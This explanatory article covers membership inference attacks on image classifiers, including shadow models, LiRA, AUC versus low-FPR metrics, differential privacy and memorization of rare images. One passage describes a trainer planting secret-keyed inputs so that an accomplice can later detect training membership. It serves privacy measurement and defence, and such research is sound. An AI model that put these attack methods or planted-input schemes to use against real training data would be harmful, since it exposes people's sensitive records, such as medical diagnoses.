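# Why generalization techniques can raise membership inference risk for vulnerable training images in image classifiers

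## Membership inference, overfitting and the techniques meant to reduce it

A membership inference attack guesses whether an example was in a model's training set from the model's behaviour on that example. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues devised the attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) for classifiers that outsiders can query but not inspect, and researchers now routinely use it to measure how much a trained model reveals about its training data. They also linked the attack's success to overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training examples than on new ones. This link implies that techniques that improve generalization should also reduce leakage. Experiments on image classifiers have supported this in some cases and contradicted it in others, even when they tested some of the same techniques.

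### From an image to a loss

An image classifier passes a grid of pixel values through layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in those layers are the model's weights. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_i is the score for class i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Suppose a model with three classes gives a photograph the scores 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, also called confidence values, and the model predicts cat. A prediction with high confidence can still be wrong.

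The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct class. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is 0.17. If it shows a horse, the loss is 3.17. Training repeatedly draws a small random batch of images, computes the gradient (the direction in which a change of weights would raise the batch's loss fastest) and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training takes many epochs. Every image therefore repeatedly pushes the weights towards a higher probability for its own label.

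An attacker looks for that push. Members are images that were in the training set, and non-members are images from the same source that were not. If the sources differed, an attack could succeed by telling hospital photographs from holiday photographs, without detecting anything about training. In Shokri and colleagues' attack, the attacker trains shadow models, which are imitations of the target whose members the attacker knows, and studies how their outputs differ between members and non-members.

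Most pictures could be revealed as training images without anyone minding. But suppose a clinic trains a classifier to sort photographs of melanomas by stage, using only its own cancer patients. Someone who submits a photograph of an acquaintance's skin and concludes that it was in the training set has learned that the acquaintance was diagnosed with cancer. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between membership in a training set from the general population, which may be harmless, and membership in a disease-specific one, which is a direct proxy for medical information.

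Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, set a much stricter standard. They argue that an attack discloses a private attribute beyond doubt only if the training set covers a whole population and all records matching what the attacker knows share the same value of that attribute. Otherwise the person can plausibly deny having the attribute. This argument is stronger for a table of ages and postcodes than for photographs, because two people's photographs rarely match. They also accept that revealing membership can itself breach privacy when every member has the sensitive condition. Their requirement that the attacker's prior knowledge be realistic is harder to meet in the melanoma case, because few people have the exact picture that went into a clinic's dataset.

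### Two measures of overfitting

The usual measure of overfitting is the accuracy gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. It is easy to compute but discards most of the classifier's output, since an image counts as correct whether its class received a probability of 51% or 99.9%.

The loss ratio keeps that information. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) defines the ratio as average test loss divided by average training loss. Two invented models show how much the measures can differ. Each correctly classifies all of its members and 94 out of 100 non-members. For simplicity, each model assigns the same correct-class probability to every image within a group.

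| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 6 points | 6 points |
| Probability of correct class, members | 0.90 | 0.997 |
| Same, for the 94 non-members classified correctly | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Same, for the 6 non-members classified wrongly | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Average training loss | 0.105 | 0.003 |
| Average test loss | 0.217 | 0.208 |
| Loss ratio | 2.1 | 69 |

The two models have identical accuracy, and both would pass as "non-overfitted" under the 10-point threshold that Jebreel and colleagues adopt and call permissive. Their test losses are also nearly equal. The difference is in the training loss, which is almost zero for model B.

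That difference helps an attacker considerably. Model A's predicted odds on the correct class are 9 to 1 for a member and about 7 to 1 for a typical non-member. Model B's are roughly 330 to 1 and 32 to 1. The odds for real images vary widely around these typical values, which makes a difference between 7 and 9 much harder to detect than a tenfold one.

### What the techniques change

A generalization technique is any change to training meant to improve accuracy on unseen images. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, sort such techniques by whether they alter the data, the network's architecture, the training procedure or the loss function, and add that no technique guarantees an improvement.

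Two of the techniques change the training data. Data augmentation trains the model on copies of each image that have been shifted, rotated, flipped or changed in brightness, usually with the original label. Label smoothing changes only the label, by moving some of the probability from the correct class to the others. With ten classes, the target for a cat image might go from 100% cat to 91% cat and 1% for each of the other nine, so predicting cat with a probability close to 1 no longer gives the lowest loss.

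In the architecture, dropout switches off a different random selection of neurons for each batch, which stops a prediction from depending on a few of them. Normalization layers rescale the values that pass between layers. Batch normalization uses the mean and variance of the current batch, while group normalization uses statistics from within a single image.

Early stopping halts training once performance on a held-out validation set no longer improves. Weight averaging runs training as usual but uses an average of the weights over many steps as the model. Transfer learning starts with a network already trained on a large collection, such as the photograph database ImageNet, and adjusts it to the new task, often in only a few epochs.

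The remaining techniques act on the loss function. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so training fits the data less closely to keep the weights smaller. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Repeating this favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

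Label smoothing, early stopping and weight averaging are all called generalization techniques, but they work very differently. Label smoothing directly limits how high a probability the model is trained to give a training image's label, and early stopping can end training before the training loss gets near zero. The definition of weight averaging includes neither effect. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques on the Interplay Among Privacy, Utility, and Fairness* (Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues, 2024) describes it as improving accuracy on both training and validation data. If test accuracy improves more than training accuracy, such a technique can narrow the gap between them without making the model fit its training images any less closely.

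### Differential privacy

None of the techniques above comes with a limit on what an attacker can learn. Differential privacy does. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call two training sets adjacent if one contains a single image-label pair that the other lacks. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any adjacent sets d and d′ and any collection S of possible results,

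Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one training image can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, which should preferably be less than one divided by the size of the training set. This limits how well an attacker who sees only the outcome can tell whether the image was included. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, but at ε = 8, a common value in work on image classifiers, it is nearly 3,000, so the formal guarantee is much weaker.

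Abadi and colleagues' algorithm, DP-SGD, obtains the guarantee by changing the gradient step:

1. It computes a separate gradient for each image in a random sample.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to a tenth of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, divides by the nominal sample size and moves the weights.
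4. A running tally, the privacy accountant, adds up the privacy cost of all the steps.

Clipping caps how far any one image can move the weights in a step, and the noise makes a movement of that size hard to detect. Both interfere with learning, so differentially private models usually lose accuracy. The method also rules out batch normalization, which mixes information between the images in a batch, so Hassanpour and colleagues use group normalization instead. The guarantee as stated covers one image, so a patient who contributed five photographs gets a weaker guarantee unless the developer does the privacy accounting per patient.

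### The expectation and the results against it

Much of the evidence on generalization and leakage comes from two public collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, so it has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The pictures are not sensitive, but they are useful because experimenters choose which ones a model trains on and can therefore check every guess an attack makes. Shokri and colleagues expected more leakage with more classes, reasoning informally that the model must then store more information about its training data to tell the classes apart.

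Their general explanation was overfitting. They argued that a model that generalizes poorly leaks information about its training inputs, so in this case the same remedy helps both privacy and accuracy. They judged regularization, which includes weight decay and dropout, both necessary and useful, but warned that too much of it ruins the model. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) then made the connection to overfitting mathematically precise in many settings, and *ML-Leaks* (2018) related attack performance on different datasets to the gap between training and test accuracy. The expectation that reducing overfitting reduces the risk is still standard. The review *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* describes the attack as exploiting a side effect of overfitting and lists dropout, weight decay and early stopping among the defences.

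Shokri and colleagues were more careful, writing that more overfitting meant more leakage only among models of the same type. One of their models leaked more than another that overfitted more, and they wrote that overfitting was "not the only factor" in leakage. Later work on memorization lends some support to this reservation. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes learning common patterns from retaining details peculiar to single examples, and cites evidence that overfitting does not cause the latter.

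When Hassanpour and colleagues added one generalization technique after another to ordinary, non-private training, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank, but the attack's AUC, the probability that it scores a random member above a random non-member, ended higher than it began. Jebreel and Sánchez used well-tuned augmentation, dropout and weight decay, and found that the attack became much weaker while test accuracy stayed close to its original level. Both teams narrowed the accuracy gap, so a developer cannot predict from the gap alone whether the attack will become stronger or weaker.

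## How an attack scores an image and what AUC measures

A membership inference attack computes a numerical score from a model's output on an image and guesses that the image is a "member" of the training set if the score passes a threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the task as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a member or a fresh image from the same source, along with its correct label. The attacker, who can query the model and has access to similar data, must guess whether the image is a member. Attacks differ mainly in how they compute the score, and that choice can change whether a generalization technique appears to raise or lower risk.

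### One rule for every image

The simplest attack uses the loss. Training lowers the loss on members, so the attacker flags every image whose loss is low enough. This is the same as flagging every image whose correct class gets a high enough probability. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* introduced the attack, whose accuracy came "surprisingly close" to that of Shokri and colleagues' much more elaborate method.

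Another version uses the highest probability the model gives to any class, which spares the attacker from needing the correct label but ignores whether the prediction is right. The photograph from the earlier example, with probabilities of 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for horse, scores 84% whether it shows a cat or a horse. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes, has the same blind spot. Modified entropy brings the label back in. In the version that Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, tested, the score of an image with correct class y is

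(1 − p_y) ln(p_y) + Σ_{c≠y} p_c ln(1 − p_c).

The score reaches its maximum of 0 when the model puts all its probability on the correct class. The photograph scores −0.04 if it shows a cat and −4.6 if it shows a horse.

Shokri and colleagues used machine learning to find the rule instead. For their CIFAR experiments, they trained 100 shadow models, queried each with its own training images and an equal number of other images, and labelled the outputs "in" or "out". They then used these labelled outputs to train a separate attack classifier for each image class, because a model's typical output depends on the true class.

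Their results are now dated because the target models were badly overfitted. The CIFAR-10 target, trained on 15,000 images, reached only 60% test accuracy. The attack flagged almost every member, and in the median class 71% of the images it flagged were members. Since there were equal numbers of members and non-members, it also flagged about 41% of the non-members.

All these attacks apply one rule to every image, or at best to every image in a class, although some images are far easier to classify than others. A model may give the correct label a probability of 99% for a plain photograph of a car it never trained on, and 88% for an oddly lit car only because it trained on that image. Any confidence threshold that flags the second car also wrongly flags the first. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that adjusting the threshold for each image makes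 the attack much stronger.

### LiRA

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues devised, compares the target's confidence on an image with the confidence that other models have in the same image. For each image, the attacker:

1. Trains shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that half of the models train on the image (the "in" models) and half do not (the "out" models).
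2. Records the probability p that each shadow model gives the correct class and converts it to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.
3. Fits one normal distribution to the values from the "in" models, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to the values from the "out" models, with μ_out and σ_out.
4. Queries the target model, converts its probability in the same way, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve.

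The result is the likelihood ratio

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²),

where N is the density of the normal distribution. A ratio of 50 means that the target's output is 50 times as likely if the image was in the training set as if it was not.

Step 2 converts probabilities to log-odds because probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, where a normal distribution fits them badly. The cross-entropy loss is not close to normal either, but the log-odds are. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more members at the same rate of false alarms than the likelihood-ratio test, provided the attacker has the right distributions. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) point out in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* that this makes LiRA the optimal attack when the shadow models' outputs are normal.

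Here are the two cars again, with invented values for the shadow models and a standard deviation of 1 throughout.

| | Plain car (non-member) | Oddly lit car (member) |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability for "car" | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Target's log-odds | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Mean log-odds, "in" models | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Mean log-odds, "out" models | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.9 | 49 |

A confidence threshold ranks the plain car as more likely to be a training image, but LiRA ranks the oddly lit car much higher because models that never trained on it usually misclassify it. A probability of 88% for the correct class is therefore strong evidence that the target model trained on that image.

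Training new models for every image would take too much compute, so Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models, each on a random half of the dataset. Every image was in half of the training sets, so the same models could be used for all images. They also measured how much each part of the attack added on CIFAR-10 when it could wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members. A single loss threshold for all images identified none of the members. Setting a separate threshold for each image raised the share identified to 1.7%, and fitting normal distributions to the log-odds raised it to 5.6%. The share reached 8.4% when they also queried the target model with mirrored and shifted copies of the image, like those used in its training.

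This is the online form of LiRA, which needs shadow models trained on the image being tested. The offline form uses only "out" models and measures how unusual the target's confidence would be for a non-member, so the attacker doesn't have to train new models for each new image. Carlini and colleagues found that the offline form identified at most a fifth fewer members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the same code and got much weaker results. Their own attack, RMIA, unlike LiRA, compares the image with many others from the population. It divides the target's probability for each image by the average across shadow models, and the score is the share of the other images with a lower ratio than the candidate's. Its advantage is greatest when the attacker has only a few shadow models.

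### From scores to AUC

At a given threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold, and AUC is the area under that curve.

Suppose four members score 9, 6, 5 and 2, and four non-members score 7, 4, 3 and 1. Start with a threshold above 9 and lower it gradually. Each time it passes a member, the curve rises by a quarter. Each time it passes a non-member, the curve moves a quarter to the right and gains a strip of area underneath. The height of that strip is the share of members that score above that non-member: 1/4 for the non-member with 7, 3/4 for those with 4 and 3, and 1 for the one with 1. The area is therefore

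(1/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1) / 4 = 11/16 ≈ 0.69.

AUC can also be calculated by counting pairs. Four members and four non-members make 16 pairs, and the member has the higher score in 11 of them. Counting pairs always gives the same result as averaging the strips, so AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Colak, Mutlu and colleagues (2012) estimate AUC this way in *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*, counting a tie as half a point.

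Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, also interpret AUC as the average TPR over all possible FPRs. They point out that AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A global threshold attack therefore has the same AUC whether the attacker uses the probability of the correct class, the loss or the log-odds. The choice does matter in LiRA, because it changes the fitted distributions and therefore the order of the images.

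### Why spread matters

If the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions, AUC has a simple formula. Draw a random member's score from a distribution with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and a random non-member's from one with μ_out and σ_out. The difference between the two draws is also normal, with mean μ_in − μ_out and variance σ_in² + σ_out². The member outranks the non-member when this difference is positive, so

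AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The difference between the means is only half of the formula. If it shrinks while the spreads shrink faster, AUC rises. The same model also gives the TPR at any chosen FPR, from Colak and colleagues' formula for the curve:

TPR = Φ((μ_in − μ_out + σ_out Φ⁻¹(FPR)) / σ_in).

For an FPR of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(FPR) is −3.09. Five invented cases show how the quantities interact.

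| Case | Difference of means | σ_in | σ_out | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 2 | 2 | 76% | 1.8% |
| Means closer, same spread | 1 | 2 | 2 | 64% | 0.5% |
| Means closer, much less spread | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 92% | 14% |
| Members more spread out | 2 | 2.65 | 1 | 76% | 34% |
| Non-members more spread out | 2 | 1 | 2.65 | 76% | practically 0 |

Halving the difference of means weakens the attack if nothing else changes, but if the standard deviations also fall to a quarter of their original values, AUC rises from 76% to 92%. A generalization technique can therefore bring the average outputs on members and non-members closer together and still make the two groups easier to tell apart. The accuracy gap does not measure spread, so it cannot reveal this effect.

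The meaning of "spread" depends on the attack. For a global threshold, it is the variation among images, mostly because some are easier than others, while for a single image under LiRA, it is the variation among models trained on different random samples. Tobaben and colleagues prove that with equal spreads, ample data and unlimited shadow models, the TPR for one image at a fixed FPR depends only on (μ_in − μ_out)/σ. A technique that lowers σ by making training more consistent from run to run would therefore expose the image more, even if the two means stayed the same.

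Researchers calculate the AUC they report for LiRA by pooling the likelihood ratios of thousands of images, and those ratios do not follow two normal curves. The formula therefore shows which way AUC will move when spread or distance changes, but it does not predict the published figures.

### When AUC and TPR at low FPR disagree

The last two rows of the table have the same AUC, yet one attack identifies a third of the members almost without error and the other identifies none. The highest scores belong almost entirely to members when members' scores vary more than non-members' scores. If non-members' scores vary more, non-members have the highest scores, and the attack's AUC comes from the bottom of the ranking, where low scores correctly identify images that were not in the training set.

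Real loss thresholds behave much like the latter case. Carlini and colleagues applied one to a CIFAR-10 model with a test accuracy of 92%, and it classified membership correctly for 60% of images. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, because the model gave easy images a very low loss whether or not it had trained on them. Among the 1% with the highest losses, which the attack labeled non-members, it was right every time.

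Jebreel and Sánchez found the same disagreement in 2026 when they compared attacks on their baseline CIFAR-10 models. They used 256 shadow models for LiRA. They trained each target model on about 30,000 images, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to about 30 false alarms.

| Attack | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Members identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global threshold | 59.97% | 0.097% | about 29 |
| Offline LiRA | 55.58% | 3.262% | about 980 |
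| Online LiRA | 76.48% | 10.268% | about 3,080 |

The global threshold has a higher AUC than offline LiRA. At the strict setting, however, it flags members no more often than non-members, while offline LiRA identifies more than thirty times as many members. Zarifzadeh and colleagues had earlier found the same reversal on CIFAR-10 at an even stricter FPR of 0.01%. There, a loss threshold with an AUC of 58% identified 0.01% of members, while offline LiRA, with an AUC of 55%, identified 1.37%.

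Two attacks can also have the same AUC for different reasons. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares a new attack with one based on gradient size, and both reach an AUC of about 0.81 on CIFAR-10. The gradient attack scored this high because non-members happened to receive low confidence in that experiment, and it identified far fewer members than the new attack at very low FPRs.

The strict measure is useful because an attacker needs flagged images to be likely members. Suppose one candidate image in a hundred is a member. An attack that identifies every member at an FPR of 10% also flags about ten non-members for each member, so a flagged image is probably not a member. At an FPR of 0.1%, online LiRA in the table above flags about one non-member for each member it identifies. Jebreel and colleagues therefore regard FPRs above 10% as irrelevant in practice, although they make up nine tenths of the range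 over which AUC averages.

Carlini and colleagues illustrate the point with two hypothetical attacks. One always determines membership correctly for a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a privacy threat.

TPR at low FPR is noisy because it depends on a small number of false alarms. Li and colleagues found results at an FPR of 0.001% too unstable to rely on and preferred 0.1%. Nearly identical pairs of images in CIFAR are another problem, because a model that memorizes one of a pair will make the other look like a member. Published figures also usually assume that the threshold suits the target model exactly. Jebreel and Sánchez object that an outside attacker has to set the threshold from shadow models, so the true FPR may differ from the intended one. AUC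 needs no threshold and varies less, so it is a reasonable measure of how far members and non-members differ overall, but it is a poor measure of whether any particular person is exposed.

### Which members the attacks find

Li and colleagues tested whether attacks find the images that a model has memorized. For each training image in CIFAR-100, they took an existing memorization score, which measures how much less likely a model is to classify the image correctly when it is trained without that image. They trained 128 networks on random halves of the dataset's 60,000 images and used ten of the networks as targets for seven attacks. They sorted the images into 20 groups by memorization score and checked how many of the training images in each group each attack identified.

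| Attack | Rule | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | one threshold for all images | 75.62% | 0.08% |
| Loss | one threshold for all images | 75.48% | 0.14% |
| Modified entropy | one threshold for all images | 75.66% | 0.21% |
| Shadow-model classifier | learned from shadow models' outputs | 76.50% | 0.32% |
| Confidence adjusted by "in" and "out" models | adjusted to each image | 79.75% | 4.95% |
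| Confidence adjusted by "out" models only | adjusted to each image | 76.42% | 19.09% |
| LiRA | likelihood ratio for each image | 80.31% | 25.71% |

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when members and non-members are equally common. The seven attacks differ by at most five percentage points in balanced accuracy, but at an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identifies about 320 times as many members as the attack based on highest confidence. The shadow-model classifier and the attack that adjusts confidence using "out" models have almost equal balanced accuracy, but their TPRs differ by a factor of 60.

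With the three global thresholds and the shadow-model classifier, the more strongly the model had memorized an image, the less likely the attack was to identify it as a training image. Memorized images tend to be unusual, and the model is often less confident about them than about an easy image it wasn't trained on, so an attacker who raises the threshold to avoid false alarms misses them first. By contrast, the attacks that adjust to each image identified more strongly memorized images more often. LiRA was also better than the other two at finding weakly memorized members, which Li and colleagues attribute to its use of spread as well as averages.

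Memorization scores and LiRA both compare models trained with and without an image, so some of this agreement is built in. The TPRs do not have this problem because Li and colleagues checked them against the actual training sets.

The choice of attack can therefore determine whether a generalization technique looks safe. When Li and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 models trained with different kinds of data augmentation, the accuracy gap had a correlation of 0.708 with the success of the highest-confidence attack and 0.221 with the success of LiRA. Much of the early evidence that closing the gap protects privacy came from threshold attacks, whose success depends heavily on the average difference between members and non-members. A technique that narrows this difference but leaves unusual images memorized will look protective under such an attack but much less so under LiRA.

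A weak attack can also hide an improvement. In Jebreel and Sánchez's experiments, the global threshold's TPR at 0.1% FPR stayed close to 0.1% with and without stronger regularization, so it missed the large fall that online LiRA detected.

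## Why a small average gap does not protect every image

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* proves that some attack always works when the accuracy gap is large, and that an attack can also work when the gap is small. Both results concern averages, but a model with a small average gap can still have many training images that an attacker can pick out with near certainty.

### What the gap guarantees

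An attack's membership advantage is TPR − FPR, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The paper relates this to the average generalization error,

R_gen = E[loss on a fresh image] − E[loss on a training image],

where the averages run over random training sets as well as over images. R_gen therefore describes a training procedure, and a single trained model can differ from it.

Suppose the loss never exceeds some constant B. An attacker who observes a loss of ℓ on an image can answer "non-member" with probability ℓ/B and "member" otherwise. The theorem states that for this attacker

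advantage = R_gen / B.

On average, the attacker flags a training image as a member with probability 1 − E[training loss]/B and a fresh image with probability 1 − E[fresh loss]/B. The difference is R_gen/B.

The theorem covers the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, but not cross-entropy loss, which has no maximum unless someone caps it. With the 0–1 loss, B is 1, the attacker flags every image that the model classifies correctly, and the advantage equals the expected accuracy gap. A model with 100% training accuracy and 94% test accuracy, like models A and B in the earlier table, gives this attacker an advantage of 0.06 and an AUC of 0.53.

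This equality holds for one crude attack. An attacker can choose a better one, so the gap is a lower bound on the best attack's advantage but not an upper bound. For example, a model might give the correct class a probability of 99.9% on every member and 90% on every non-member. It classifies every image correctly, so its accuracy gap is zero, yet a threshold at 95% perfectly separates members from non-members.

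Another of the paper's theorems shows that even a gap in loss can be a misleading measure of risk. It applies to models that predict a number, with errors that follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If an attacker knows the standard deviation of the errors on members and on new data, the attacker's advantage depends only on the ratio of the two. If they are 1 and 1.1, the gap in average squared error is 0.21 and the advantage is about 5%. If they are 0.1 and 0.2, the gap is 0.03 but the advantage is 32%.

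The paper also shows that an attack can succeed without overfitting, using a dishonest training procedure. For each training image, the trainer uses a secret key to compute a random-looking second input and a random label, and adds this pair to the training data. An accomplice who has the key can recompute the pair for any candidate image and check whether the model returns the expected label. With ten classes and five keys, a non-member would pass all five checks by chance about once in 100,000 times. The average generalization error hardly changes, because ordinary images almost never coincide with the secret inputs. When the researchers trained convolutional networks this way, the accomplice could recover membership and the models lost very little accuracy. Few developers would sabotage their own model, so the construction proves only that a small gap and almost complete leakage can coexist.

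Differential privacy limits every attack. If a training procedure is ε-differentially private with respect to replacing one example, the paper proves that no attacker's advantage exceeds e^ε − 1. This limit is informative only when ε is below about 0.69, because at larger values it exceeds 1, the maximum advantage any attack can have.

### From the average to single images

Like average attack accuracy, an advantage of 0.06 cannot show whether every image is slightly exposed or 6% are completely exposed, so one needs a measure for each image. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined one. For a training algorithm A, a training set S and its i-th image x_i with label y_i, the memorization score is

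mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i | h trained on S] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i | h trained on S without image i].

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. If 98% of models trained on a photograph classify it correctly and 30% of models trained on the same images without it do, its score is 0.68. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when the score is above a fixed value such as 0.5.

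A high score is a sign that an image is exposed, but the score can miss exposed images because it only measures whether the predicted label is right. An image that models classify correctly with or without training on it scores 0, even if training on it raises the model's confidence from 90% to 99.9%. LiRA uses that confidence, so it may still identify the image as a training image.

Feldman notes that the average memorization score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, in expectation over training sets. A model trained without an image treats it like any other new image, so the probability of classifying it correctly averages out to test accuracy without the image in the training set and to training accuracy with it. The same average score can therefore come from different numbers of exposed images.

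A model with 50,000 training images might at first fully memorize 1,000 of them, each with a score of 1, while the other 49,000 have an average score of 0.03. The developer then adds a technique that removes the 3-point gap on ordinary images, but the model now memorizes 1,500 images.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fully memorized images | 1,000 (2%) | 1,500 (3%) |
| Gap on the remaining images | 3 points | 0 |
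| Overall accuracy gap | 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 3 = 4.94 points | 0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 0 = 3 points |
| Advantage of flagging every correctly classified image | 0.049 | 0.03 |

The gap has fallen by about two fifths, but the number of fully exposed images has risen by half. This could happen if the first model misclassified 500 rare images even after training on them, so they scored 0, and the second model fitted them. Training accuracy might then rise from 99% to 100% and test accuracy from 94% to 97%, making the second model better by every usual measure.

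AUC would not reveal the problem here. Suppose an attacker can tell with certainty whether a memorizable image was in the training set, and for other images checks only whether the prediction is correct. Suppose also that memorizable images are equally common among members and non-members. This attack's AUC falls slightly, from 53.4% to 53.0%, while its TPR at an FPR near zero rises from 2% to 3%. Additional memorized images can therefore account for a rise in the number of people exposed, but AUC would rise only if the model memorized many more images or its confidence on ordinary images changed.

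Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) make a similar point in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research. They reject defining memorization as the generalization gap because the gap is an average and cannot identify the memorized images. They add that memorizing some images improves performance on new ones, whereas overfitting worsens it.

### Why accurate models memorize rare images

Feldman's explanation begins with the variety inside a class. Pictures labelled "bird" include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these subtypes are common, but a long tail of rare ones makes up a substantial share of all pictures. In any training set, many rare subtypes will appear exactly once.

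Suppose a training set of n images contains one picture of an owl seen from below. If such pictures make up about one in n of all bird pictures, the model will be given more of them to classify, and learning the label from this one example will help. Learning it is useless if no similar picture ever appears again. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorize the useless rare images to get the benefit of the useful ones. It may also have to memorize a mislabelled image if the image's subtype is so rare that no other training examples contradict the label.

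Feldman turned this into a theorem about a simplified world in which every subtype has one correct label and the algorithm does not know in advance how common each subtype is. Counting only images whose subtype appears once, the theorem gives

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of such images the model gets wrong),

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here α is the frequency of a subtype. The chance that a subtype appears exactly once among n images is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subtypes that appeared once. Each time the model fails to fit the only training image of a subtype, its expected error rate on future images rises by τ₁.

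Feldman's example has 50,000 training images and 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the images are then the only ones of their subtype, and τ₁ is 0.47/n. An algorithm that does not fit these images has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible, which is roughly 15% for ten equally common classes. If few subtypes had frequencies near 1/n, τ₁ would be negligible and memorization would barely reduce error.

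The conclusion also assumes that the algorithm cannot infer a rare subtype's label from the other images, and that learning one example of a subtype helps it classify others of the same subtype. Feldman proves that the second assumption holds for some simple classifiers and argues that it probably holds for deep networks.

One objection comes from experiments by Arpit and colleagues, who found that some regularization methods reduced a network's ability to fit random labels with little effect on its accuracy when trained on real ones, and concluded that learning does not require memorization. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly while reaching at most 78% test accuracy, so they must have memorized many real labels. In the only two cases where the networks did not quite fit the training set, test accuracy fell along with the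 ability to fit random labels.

### The test on real photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for these effects in real image collections. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each model trained on a random 70% of the data, and for every image they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not. Removing one image at a time and retraining would have taken millions of training runs for 50,000 images.

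About 32% of ImageNet's training images had estimated memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. MNIST, which has little variety and many examples of each digit, showed much less memorization.

The difference of 0.8 points is modest, and the memorized images included outliers and mislabelled ones. Pairs of training and test images provide stronger support. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which including a memorized training image raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. In ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set). For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect this large, as the theory predicts for subtypes that appear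 once. The two images in a pair usually looked alike.

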